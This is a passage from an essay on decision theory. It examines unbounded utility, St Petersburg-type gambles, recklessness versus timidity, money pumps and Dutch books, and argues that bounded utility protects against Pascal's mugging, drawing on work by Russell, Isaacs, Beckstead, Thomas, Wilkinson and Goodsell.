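Every part has improved, so by dominance the new mixture is better than L. But it gives each Xₙ the same overall chance as L does. The chance of X₀ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. The chance of X₁ is half of 1/2, the chance of X₂ is half of 1/4, and so on. The new mixture is therefore L, so L is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

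The proof does not involve a utility function. It does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of prospects, or even that its preferences are transitive. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it does assume that a two-stage gamble is the same prospect as a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances.

The contradiction does not depend on coin flips either. If each outcome is worse than a 99.9% chance of the next one, with X₀ otherwise, the same contradiction follows from a prospect that gives successive outcomes chances of 0.001, 0.001 × 0.999, 0.001 × 0.999² and so on.

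### Unlimited gains and unlimited losses

A second proof does not use dominance over infinite mixtures, which someone might reject because it compares two endless lists part by part. It uses only the weaker principle that a mixture is better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is better than that outcome, and worse if every part is worse. However, the proof also assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good.

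Take a gamble that pays 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, in happy or unhappy days, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Any two neighbouring payoffs have chances in the ratio two to one, so we can treat a pair of them as a small gamble with chances of 2/3 and 1/3. There are two ways to pair them:

| Grouping | Parts | Average of each part |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the start | (1, −3), (9, −27), … | −1/3, −3, … |
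| The first payoff alone, then pairs | 1, (−3, 9), (−27, 81), … | 1, 1, 9, … |

Every part of the first grouping is worse than nothing, so the whole gamble is worse than nothing, yet every part of the second grouping is better than nothing, so the same gamble is also better than nothing. Rearranging the terms of the Pasadena game also changed its apparent value, but that problem came from trying to add the terms up. Here each part has at most two outcomes, and the contradiction comes from preferences alone.

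The conflict remains even if we allow a margin for error. In the first grouping, every part of the gamble is worse than a quarter of an unhappy day, so we might require only that the whole gamble be worse than nothing. In the second, every part is better than a sure half-day of happiness, so we might require only that the whole be better than nothing.

### The same conflict without expected utility

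Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, derive a similar conflict from recklessness, and an agent can be reckless without calculating expected utilities. They note that recklessness is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Given any sure good, a fanatical agent prefers even an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite good.

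The conflict involves two dominance principles. Under outcome-outcome dominance, prospect A is at least as good as prospect B if A's outcome would be at least as good as B's no matter what happens. Under prospect-outcome dominance, A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B.

The problem case starts with any payoff x₀. By recklessness, there is a payoff x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. There is also an x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, an x₃ so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. These payoffs define a gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

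By outcome-outcome dominance, this gamble is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ with nothing otherwise, which is better than getting x₂ for certain. The same reasoning shows the gamble is better than every other payoff it offers. Prospect-outcome dominance then implies that the gamble is better than itself. A reckless agent whose preferences are transitive must therefore violate one of the two principles.

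Beckstead and Thomas find both principles compelling, especially outcome-outcome dominance, because these cases involve only the value of the outcomes, not rights or unfairness. They call the result "a serious strike against recklessness".

### A ticket with no fair price

Russell and Isaacs illustrate the problem with a character called Lin. She values every dollar equally, maximises expected value in gambles with finitely many outcomes, and always prefers a dominant option to the one it dominates. She wonders how much to bid for a St Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars.

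For any whole number n, a version of the ticket that pays nothing after flip n is worth n dollars to her. The full ticket dominates every such version, so she values it above any finite sum.

The ticket is worth more than any finite sum, but it doesn't follow that it is worth an infinite amount. Suppose Lin has something she values above every finite sum, such as true love. The ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum, so keeping what she has dominates trading it for the ticket. The same is true of anything else better than every finite sum.

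No sure outcome could be exactly as good as the ticket, so the only fair price for it would be something equally uncertain, such as another ticket. By contrast, a one-in-six chance of a dollar is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and a coin with that value could exist even though nobody makes one. Because the ticket has no such equivalent, Russell and Isaacs conclude that no theory can represent Lin's preferences by giving each prospect a utility that some outcome could also have, even if the theory allows many different infinite utilities.

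### The wasted fare

Lin wins the auction and holds ticket A. A stranger across town offers her $100 and ticket B in exchange for A. Ticket B is for the same game, played with a separate coin. The round trip costs $50. The tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so Lin prefers B plus a net $50 to A, and she sets off.

On the stranger's porch, she checks her phone and learns that ticket B's coin first landed heads on its fourth flip, so B pays $16. Her own ticket, A, is still unplayed, and she values it at more than $116. She therefore goes home without knocking, still holding A but $50 poorer.

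She would also have gone home after any other result, because B was certain to pay a finite sum. If she had stayed at home, she would have been $50 better off however the coins landed.

The story assumes that she can compare the tickets, but not that she regards them as equally good. If she did not prefer B plus $50 to A, then A would be at least as good to her as B plus $50. She would therefore prefer A plus $50 to B, and the same story would work with the tickets exchanged.

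If Lin looks ahead, she will foresee that she would turn back, so she will stay at home. Russell and Isaacs describe another offer that loses her money even if she looks ahead. The stranger will visit her, tell her what A pays, and then offer B in exchange for A and $100. She knows she would accept, whatever A paid. But at present she regards B minus $100 as worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit. She could have paid nothing by letting the stranger come and refusing the swap.

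In both stories Lin would rather not learn something relevant to her choice. The mathematician I. J. Good proved that, under suitable idealisations, an ordinary expected utility maximiser never has a reason to avoid free information. Lin would also reject good advice. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values has seen the result for B but may only tell her what to do. The friend will advise her to keep A. Lin can predict this advice before the friend sees the result, yet she still prefers to commit to the swap.

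### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace these problems to Lin's violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle, the infinite principle that Goodsell gives up. If B is at least as good as A given each event on a finite or infinite list, B is at least as good overall (the weak half). If B is also better given at least one event, B is better overall (the strict half). Lin violates the principle because she values each unplayed ticket above any possible result of the other.

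An agent with unbounded utility can lose money by following a dominance principle. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man with a ticket, A, who can trade it for a linked ticket, B. Each will pay some power of two in dollars. If A pays $1, B pays $2. Otherwise B pays twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If A pays $4, for example, B pays about $4.57 on average. B has a higher expected payout than A whatever A pays, so the man gives up A and one cent to get B. The same odds hold in the other direction, so A has a higher expected payout than B whatever B pays. He pays another cent to swap back, and ends up with his original ticket and two cents less.

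If the list of events is finite, the principle amounts to Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) extends this reasoning to questions with infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs think such questions are normal. Before someone looks out of a window, no finite list covers everything they might see.

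The analogous principle for mixtures is Countable Independence, which compares two mixtures whose corresponding parts have the same probabilities. If each part of the first is at least as good as the corresponding part of the second, the first mixture is at least as good as the second. If some part with positive probability is also better, the first mixture is better. The dominance principle in the proof about L covers only the case in which every part is better.

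Countable Independence rules out any prospect that is better than all its own outcomes. A St Petersburg ticket is a mixture of its prizes, but it is also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so Countable Independence implies that the ticket is better than itself, which is impossible.

Russell works out exactly which complete and transitive preferences satisfy the principle. These are the preferences that we can represent by giving each outcome a possibly infinite sequence of numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two prospects, the agent compares the expected values of the first number, moves on to the second only if those are equal, and so on. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single bounded utility function is enough to represent them.

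Such an agent can value some outcomes infinitely more than others, for example by ranking prospects by their chance of salvation and using earthly goods only to break ties. But the agent cannot value each outcome in an endless series at least twice as much as the last. Countable Independence therefore allows Pascal's wager but rules out valuing every happy day equally, however many there are.

Russell and Isaacs find this surprising and are not sure what to think. They consider someone who would prefer any chance of extending their life, however small, to a sure dollar, provided the extension was long enough. Such a person seems perfectly coherent. But unless a finite lifespan can be infinitely better than a dollar, these preferences allow a gamble like Lin's ticket.

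### Excluding infinite mixtures

One reply is that an agent does not have to rank the prospects that cause the problem. L is an infinite mixture, and theories such as Fishburn's require the agent to rank only finite mixtures of the prospects they admit. This avoids the contradictions and keeps utility unbounded.

Under this restriction, the agent has no preferences about some situations that are easy to describe, and must be certain of never facing them. A stricter rule, which allows only prospects with finitely many outcomes, is hard to apply consistently. Suppose a child may grow up to face any one of infinitely many choices, each with finitely many outcomes. How her parents raise her affects what she would do in each case, so their decision has infinitely many possible outcomes. If only finitely many outcomes are possible in the whole world, one of them is at least as good as all the others,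 so utility is bounded.

A more drastic response is to stop ranking prospects by their outcomes and probabilities. This would avoid the contradictions, but maximising expected utility only makes sense if we rank prospects that way.

### Treating infinite gambles as equal

An agent could instead treat all gambles with infinite expectations as equally good. The agent would then see no benefit in adding a dollar to every prize, which violates the strict half of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. But it might hope to keep the other half, under which an option is at least as good overall if it is at least as good given each event.

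That half alone has a strange consequence. Suppose the agent has a St Petersburg ticket and can swap it for another that has only a 1/2 chance of being valid. Whatever the first ticket pays, a 1/2 chance of a valid ticket is better. So a 1/2 chance of a ticket must be at least as good as a ticket for certain, and the same is true of a one-in-a-million chance. In Pascal's wager, a tiny chance of salvation is likewise no worse than a large one, but here no prize is infinite.

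### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that anyone with unbounded utility is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues describe his bets using a fair coin tossed until it lands tails. The table shows gains and losses in dollars, and an empty cell means the bet is void in that case.

| | Never tails | Tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected value |
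|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | −1 | 3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | 9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | 21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | 45 | 0.0625 |
| All bets, without end | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The fifth bet loses $46 if tails first comes up on toss 4, and the pattern continues. The expected values of the separate bets add up to $2, but anyone who takes every bet loses $1 for certain.

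Someone who stops after finitely many bets does much better. The first four together have an expected value of about $1.94. But adding another bet always raises the expected value, so there is no best place to stop.

Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell, which is as unpleasant as Heaven is pleasant. Each evening, as his day in Hell ends, God makes the same offer. Every deal is worth taking, but if he takes them all, he stays in Hell forever.

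Whatever finite number of deals the man plans to accept, accepting one more would be better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not always require people to choose their dominant options in infinite cases. If the man could bind himself in advance, he could commit to a large finite number of deals and avoid ruin. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* also describes people who are vulnerable to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect, which gives some support to the view that people can suffer such losses without being irrational.

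This reply concedes that a perfectly rational person who cannot make binding commitments may accept a certain loss. Russell and Isaacs point out that it also does not help Lin. She had only three plans: stay at home, travel and swap, or travel and turn back. Turning back is certain to be worse than staying at home, and no plan dominates staying at home, so Lin cannot say that there was always something better.

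### Blaming the later self

Arntzenius and colleagues have another reply, which does apply to Lin. Each of her choices was reasonable when she made it. Swapping looked better than staying when she set out, and keeping her ticket looked better than swapping when she reached the porch. If she could not control what she would do on the porch, her earlier self is not at fault. Her earlier and later selves resemble the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each do what is individually rational and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

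The same excuse works against ordinary money pumps. An agent who pays to remove a long shot from a two-stage draw can also say that someone else made the later choice. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts the excuse can no longer use money pumps to defend independence in finite cases. They add that the objection to Lin can concern the plans she endorses at a single moment, before she has left home, rather than what she will do.

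*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines the claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests that we should reject it.

### Keeping only the finite principle

The remaining reply is that the Countable Sure Thing Principle is false and only the finite version is true. Goodsell shows how hard it is to accept both the countable principle and unbounded utility. He compares two St Petersburg tickets that use the same series of coin tosses and pay out when the coin lands tails. The first-toss ticket starts counting at the first toss, and the second-toss ticket starts at the second.

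| Tails first appears, ignoring toss 1, on | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-toss ticket | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| First-toss ticket if toss 1 is tails | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First-toss ticket if toss 1 is heads | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average for the first-toss ticket | 3 | 5 | 9 |

In every column the first-toss ticket is worth 1 more, so by the countable principle it is better overall. But the two tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances, so they seem equally good. Within each column, the agent compares a sure amount with a coin flip, not with a gamble of infinite expectation as in Lin's story.

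Some philosophers deny that two infinite gambles must be equally good just because their prizes have the same chances. Goodsell answers them with a third ticket that uses a fresh set of coins. He considers two runs of tosses, one with the old coins and one with the new, each ending at the first tails, and divides the possibilities by the length of the longer run. If the longer run took three tosses, for example, the first-toss ticket and the new ticket can each pay only 2, 4 or 8, with the same chances. They are equally good in this case and in every other, so by the countable principle they are equally good overall. The second-toss ticket and the new ticket are equally good for the same reason. The first-toss and second-toss tickets must then be equally good, but the countable principle already implies that the first-toss ticket is better.

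Goodsell's capped rankings show that an agent can avoid the contradiction by giving up the countable principle. That position is coherent but not necessarily correct, and Goodsell acknowledges that the reasoning it forbids is extremely tempting.

Anyone who takes this position must accept that a gamble can differ in value from each of its parts. Suppose a gamble pays 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the payoffs from the start, each pair is worth 0. But the gamble is the alternating St Petersburg game with every payoff multiplied by −1/2. Goodsell's symmetry principles imply that the alternating game is worth −1/2, so they also imply that this gamble is worth 1/4.

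They must also find grounds for the finite principle that do not extend to infinite lists. Lin's wasted fare and her refusal of free information are not such grounds, because anyone who rejects the countable principle has already accepted results like these. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that long-run arguments, and arguments from sets of simultaneous bets, do not extend to infinite lists as straightforwardly. But long-run arguments support the rule only when averages settle in a reasonable time, so they are of little use for the one-in-10^15 chances where the finite principle is most in dispute.

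## The trade-off that finite long-shot gambles force on every rule

Lin's troubles came from a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, but Beckstead and Thomas show that gambles with a few finite prizes are enough to create a paradox. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

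| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, because it offers ten times as much life and lowers the current chance by only a thousandth of its value. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades has given up a sure year and will almost certainly die that night.

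Yudkowsky had earlier devised a similar case, the lifespan dilemma, from an argument in a comment by the cryptographer Wei Dai. The LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes a choice between probably living for something like 10^(10^10) years and almost certainly dying, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 10^1000 of living unimaginably longer. Most people prefer the first option when shown only these two. But a "garden path" of small steps, each offering a vastly longer life for a tiny extra risk, makes the second look better. At the devil's rate, about 2.3 million trades would reduce a certainty to a 1 in 10^1000 chance. The entry concludes that anyone who refuses the second option seems to need either a bounded utility function or a rule other than expected utility.

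### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas's result covers other rules as well. In what follows, a payoff is a finite amount of some good, such as years of happy life or lives saved, and a gamble on a payoff yields nothing if it fails. Every rule for ranking such gambles has at least one of these properties:

- Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight fall in probability, there is some payoff and some slight fall in its probability that no finite increase in its size can make up for.
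- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that a gamble on it with that probability is better than the sure payoff.
- Non-transitivity: for some prospects, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To prove this, suppose that a rule is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. We can start with any sure payoff, lower its probability slightly, and raise the payoff enough to make the new gamble better. A finite number of such steps can bring the probability down to any positive level. If the rule is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff. This holds for any starting payoff and any positive final probability, so the rule is reckless.

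Beckstead and Thomas require a definition of closeness to count every probability within some margin of 1/2 as close to it, so one slight fall from within that margin reaches 1/2 and another goes below it. Without this requirement, the steps could shrink as they approach 1/2, as in 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, and never get past it.

Leaving the gambles unranked doesn't avoid the trilemma either. Timidity requires only that the original gamble is not worse than the one with the larger payoff, and someone who can't rank the two doesn't regard the original as worse.

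A person who accepts every trade but still prefers the first ticket to the last has non-transitive preferences. The devil can therefore exploit them with a money pump, as the trader did with the traveller. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour rejecting transitivity, but they think it fair to become more confident in that option, since they raise new problems only for the other two.

### Where the familiar rules fall

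Maximising expected utility is reckless exactly when utility has no upper bound. A gamble with probability p of winning beats a sure payoff if its prize has more than 1/p times the payoff's utility, and some finite prize is always large enough when utility is unbounded. If utility is bounded, no gamble with less than a 1/2 chance of winning can beat a sure payoff worth half the maximum.

Risk aversion alone does not prevent recklessness. Suppose death has a utility of 0, one year of life has a utility of 1, and each tenfold increase in years adds 1. Someone with these utilities stops after about 1,000 of the devil's trades, because the next tenfold increase is no longer worth the risk. But the devil can raise the prize faster. For this person, a 1 in 10^21 chance of living more than 10^(10^21) years is still better than one sure year.

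Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), treats risk aversion separately from utility. A gamble on payoff y with probability p is worth r(p) × u(y), where r is the agent's risk function. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance a weight of 1 in a million. The prize then has to be worth a million times as much as the sure payoff instead of a thousand times. If utility is unbounded, there is such a prize, so the agent is still reckless. A risk function that fell to zero below some threshold would prevent this, but only by ignoring small probabilities.

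### What timidity costs

A timid person might respond that a small fall in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 0.1 chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might hold that saving any number of lives with probability 0.099 would be no better than this. The mechanism's designers then change it repeatedly. Each change saves ten times as many lives when the mechanism works but one fewer when it malfunctions, which happens 1% of the time.

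| Design | Triggered and works (0.099) | Triggered but malfunctions (0.001) | Not triggered (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 saved | 1,000 saved | 0 |
| After 1 change | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| After 2 changes | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| After 1,000 changes | 10^1,003 | 0 | 0 |

If every change is an improvement, the last design is better than the first by transitivity, so the timid person was wrong. To avoid this, they must hold that at some point no number of extra lives makes up for the loss of one, even though the gain is 99 times as likely as the loss. This is harder to accept than refusing one of the devil's trades.

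Timidity can also make a choice depend on lives that it cannot affect. For some number of lives n and some probabilities p and q, a timid person holds that a p + q chance of n lives is no worse than a p chance of n + N lives, and this can hold even if N is a trillion times n and q is less than a trillionth of p. Suppose that n lives will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p, whatever anyone here does. One local option creates n lives with probability q, in a case where the distant lives don't exist. The other creates N lives if the distant lives do exist, and so with probability p. The second option creates a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, and nobody would hesitate to choose it if there were no distant galaxy, but the timid person denies that it is better.

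### What recklessness costs

Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any sure finite payoff. A reckless person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some long but finite happy life to a sure century of happy life. Living happily forever is better still, so they also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that to the century. They therefore reach Pascal's preference without assigning infinite utility to anything.

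With an independence-like principle, recklessness also implies that any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that an infinite payoff is impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they become more certain that it will fail.

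Such an obsession might affect today's choices much less. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever helps humanity survive and flourish is probably also the best way to reach an infinite payoff, if one is possible. But the reasons for acting would change. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be to live longer and have more time to discover how to provide infinite value, and the suffering caused by lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

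One can defend recklessness by arguing that intuitions about long shots are unreliable, partly because an offer with enormous stakes should normally make people suspect a trick. But this defence doesn't resolve infinity obsession or the conflict with dominance, which follow from arguments and not only from a feeling that the gambles are foolish.

Even someone who is nearly certain that a timid theory is right may be unable to avoid recklessness. Suppose they give some credence to several moral theories, each of which ranks prospects by its own expected utility. Suppose they too maximise expected utility, and prefer A to B whenever every theory ranks A at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

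u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

Every theory has a positive weight, so if all the theories agree that larger payoffs are better and one of them has unbounded utility, the weighted sum is unbounded however small that theory's weight. The person is then reckless. They can avoid this by following only the theory they think most likely, or by denying that rationality requires any particular response to moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas think one could reasonably treat the result as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty.

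### Can distant lives be irrelevant?

The argument about the distant galaxy relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options doesn't change which is better. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, gives a direct route from this principle to recklessness, which he and Wilkinson call fanaticism. Suppose we can create ten happy lives for certain or take a 0.4 chance of creating 30. The number of happy people in a distant galaxy happens to be correlated with the gamble:

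| | Gamble wins (0.4) | Gamble loses, case 1 (0.3) | Gamble loses, case 2 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total with the sure ten lives | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total with the gamble | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Both options lead to a total of 10, 20 or 30. The gamble has a 0.4 chance of 30 and a 0.3 chance of 10, and the sure option has these two chances reversed. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure option. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant to the choice, the gamble is also better without it.

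The same construction works for any probability. At odds of one in a million, it needs a million cases in which the gamble loses and a prize just over a million times the sure payoff. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and separability for finite gambles, and cares only about the number of happy lives, must therefore be reckless.

Russell doesn't find this persuasive, because separability fails for infinite gambles. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives. Let X and Y each create one life fewer than W with the same probabilities, so that W stochastically dominates both. An extra coin, which doesn't affect W, determines how X and Y are correlated:

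| Extra coin, then first heads on | Heads, flip 1 | Heads, flip 2 | Heads, flip 3 | Tails, flip 1 | Tails, flip 2 | Tails, flip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in both galaxies | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

By separability, replacing X with W in one galaxy is an improvement, and so is replacing Y with W in the other. W in both galaxies should therefore be better than X in one and Y in the other. But both arrangements give the same total number of lives in every case. The result adapts the proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane.

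One could keep separability for gambles with finitely many outcomes, where it is consistent with stochastic dominance and still implies recklessness. Russell objects that the reason for accepting separability, that unaffected lives are irrelevant, applies equally to infinite gambles. Someone who admits that distant lives sometimes matter should be less confident that they don't matter in finite cases.

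Another option is to keep full separability and deny that only the total number of lives matters. Suppose each galaxy's utility has an upper bound, and total utility is the sum across galaxies. Distant lives then never change which local option is better. But a galaxy can become so good that no further improvement there makes up for a large loss elsewhere. Total utility is bounded in this model, so the model is not reckless. Russell proves that full separability, stochastic dominance and some modest assumptions about outcomes together rule out recklessness.

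### Wilkinson's argument

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends recklessness. The argument Wilkinson thinks strongest needs a weaker form of separability, which Russell calls background independence. If one local option is better than another, it remains better when we add a known, fixed background, such as a certain number of happy people in ancient Egypt. This principle explains why we needn't study Egyptology before choosing a policy for people alive today.

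The argument then uses Tarsney's result about background uncertainty. If Methuselah, in Tarsney's example, prefers the sure 100 years to the gamble on 1,500, stochastic dominance requires him to switch once the magic box is added. But if he knew what the box would add, background independence would lead him back to the sure 100 years, whatever the number was.

Wilkinson replaces the box with the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know even less than about ancient Egypt. For anyone who isn't reckless, there is some sure good and some probability of winning a prize such that they won't call the gamble better, however large the prize. But if the possible backgrounds are spread widely enough, a large enough prize makes the gamble stochastically dominate the sure good. They must therefore call the gamble better now, while knowing that after years of archaeology they would deny it, whatever they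 found. Wilkinson calls this "far more absurd than simply accepting Fanaticism".

Russell calls the principle behind this judgement Negative Reflection: if A is not better than B given each possible answer to some question, then A is not better than B before we know the answer. For someone who can rank every pair of prospects, this is equivalent to the weak half of the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

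### Russell's theorem

Russell proves that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together rule out recklessness. Suppose two St Petersburg gambles, X and Y, use separate coins. X pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, and Y pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities.

1. Y has a better chance of reaching every payoff above 2, and the same chance of at least 2, so by stochastic dominance Y is better than X.
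2. Now ask what Y will pay. Like Lin's unplayed ticket, X is better than any possible answer, so Y is not better than X given any answer.
3. By Negative Reflection, Y is not better than X, which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't require expected utility. As the last section showed, a reckless agent can always find finite prizes that make a gamble better than each of its payoffs. Russell's 2021 working paper, *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, builds X from such prizes and defines Y so that it gives the next prize up in each case.

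Wilkinson's premises therefore contradict one another, because together they imply recklessness, while two of them imply that it is false. Russell's theorem doesn't show that recklessness is false, since one can reject Negative Reflection. But Wilkinson's argument then loses the premise that made the archaeology case absurd.

Negative Reflection also conflicts with stochastic dominance when some options are incomparable. Suppose neither a mountain hike nor a good show is better than the other, even if we add a free sticker to one of them. One option gives the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads and the show if it lands tails, and another gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first is better by stochastic dominance, but it isn't better given heads or given tails. People who accept such incomparability usually give up Negative Reflection. But Russell shows that a similar principle,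 with "at least as good" in place of "not better", allows incomparability and still rules out recklessness when combined with stochastic dominance.

### How far reflection extends

Wilkinson and Russell disagree about reflection. Wilkinson treats it as a requirement of rationality that supports recklessness, while Russell shows that it counts against recklessness if it applies to questions with infinitely many answers. A reckless person can restrict reflection to questions with finitely many answers, just as Savage's sure-thing principle is restricted. But Wilkinson's argument then no longer works as it stands, because his uncertain background has infinitely many possible values.

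Russell offers a replacement that shows one must be reckless about gains or about losses. It needs only the sure-thing principle, background independence and some assumptions about how outcomes compare. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of −2^−n, so that no lives have a utility of −1, one life −1/2, two lives −1/4, and so on towards zero. Adding a life to every outcome halves every expected utility and leaves the ranking unchanged, so this function satisfies background independence. It has an upper bound, so it isn't reckless about gains.

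To extend the function to unhappy lives without breaking background independence, we have to keep doubling the negative utility with each added life. One unhappy life has a utility of −2, ten have −1,024, and 30 have about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of 30 unhappy lives, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of about −1,075. This is worse than ten unhappy lives for certain, so the bound on gains leads to extreme aversion to tiny risks.

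Russell holds stochastic dominance and transitivity fixed and sets out the remaining positions:

| Position | Consequence for recklessness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reflection for all questions | Ruled out | Known facts about distant lives can affect local choices, or distant gains cannot always make up for local losses |
| Accept only the sure-thing principle | Required for gains or losses, unless one accepts a cost from the first row | One needs a reason to trust finite lists but not infinite ones |
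| Reject both | Left open | One may have reason to avoid free information even in finite cases |
| Leave many prospects unranked, as Tarsney does | Neither required nor ruled out by the arguments above | One may take a wild gamble or refuse it |

Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them. Still, his results weaken one common argument for accepting recklessness, namely that it follows from simple and general principles. Separability and reflection favour bounded utility in their most general forms, and support recklessness only when restricted to finite cases or known backgrounds.

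A defender of Wilkinson could restrict reflection differently, to questions about things that neither option affects. The restricted principle would cover what happened in the Indus Valley but not what ticket Y will pay, so Russell's proof doesn't refute it. The defender would then have to explain why it is acceptable to ignore the conclusion you know you would reach after seeing the result of Y, when it is absurd to ignore the one you know you would reach after studying the Indus Valley. In both cases, you can already predict the judgement you would make with more information, and you make the opposite one.

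## Putting a bound on utility

If every outcome has a utility between −1 and 1, every prospect has an expected utility. Each term in the sum is a probability times a utility, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the positive terms total at most 1 and the negative terms total at least −1. The sum is therefore finite and doesn't depend on the order of the terms. The Pasadena game cannot have its payoffs in units of utility, because they would soon exceed the limit.

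A bound also guarantees the countable principles that Lin violated. The expected utility of an endless mixture is the probability-weighted sum of the expected utilities of its parts. A bound keeps that sum finite, so replacing parts with better ones always raises it. A bound also limits how many of McGee's bets can be offered. If no gain can be worth more than 40 units, nobody can offer the fourth bet, which pays 45.

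Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded, but the countable principles alone do not, because they also permit someone to prefer any chance of salvation to every earthly good.

### The mugging with a cap

Measure utility from the status quo, and suppose that no benefit is worth more than 1 and that handing over the wallet costs 10⁻⁹. The agent should pay only if

p × u(promise) > 10⁻⁹.

Since u(promise) is at most 1, p has to exceed 10⁻⁹ however much the mugger promises. Hearing the probability before naming the sum no longer helps him. Bostrom's Pascal put the chance of payment at 10⁻¹⁶, so the best possible promise has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁶ for Pascal, a ten-millionth of the wallet's utility. Against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens harm, the agent needs a lower bound on utility as well as an upper bound.

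The protection depends on the ratio of the cost to the cap:

| Cap | Cost of paying | Paying requires a probability above | Pascal, at 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | Refuses |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | Refuses |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ | Pays for a large enough promise |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ | Pays for a large enough promise |

In the last row the mugger gets his way by asking for less.

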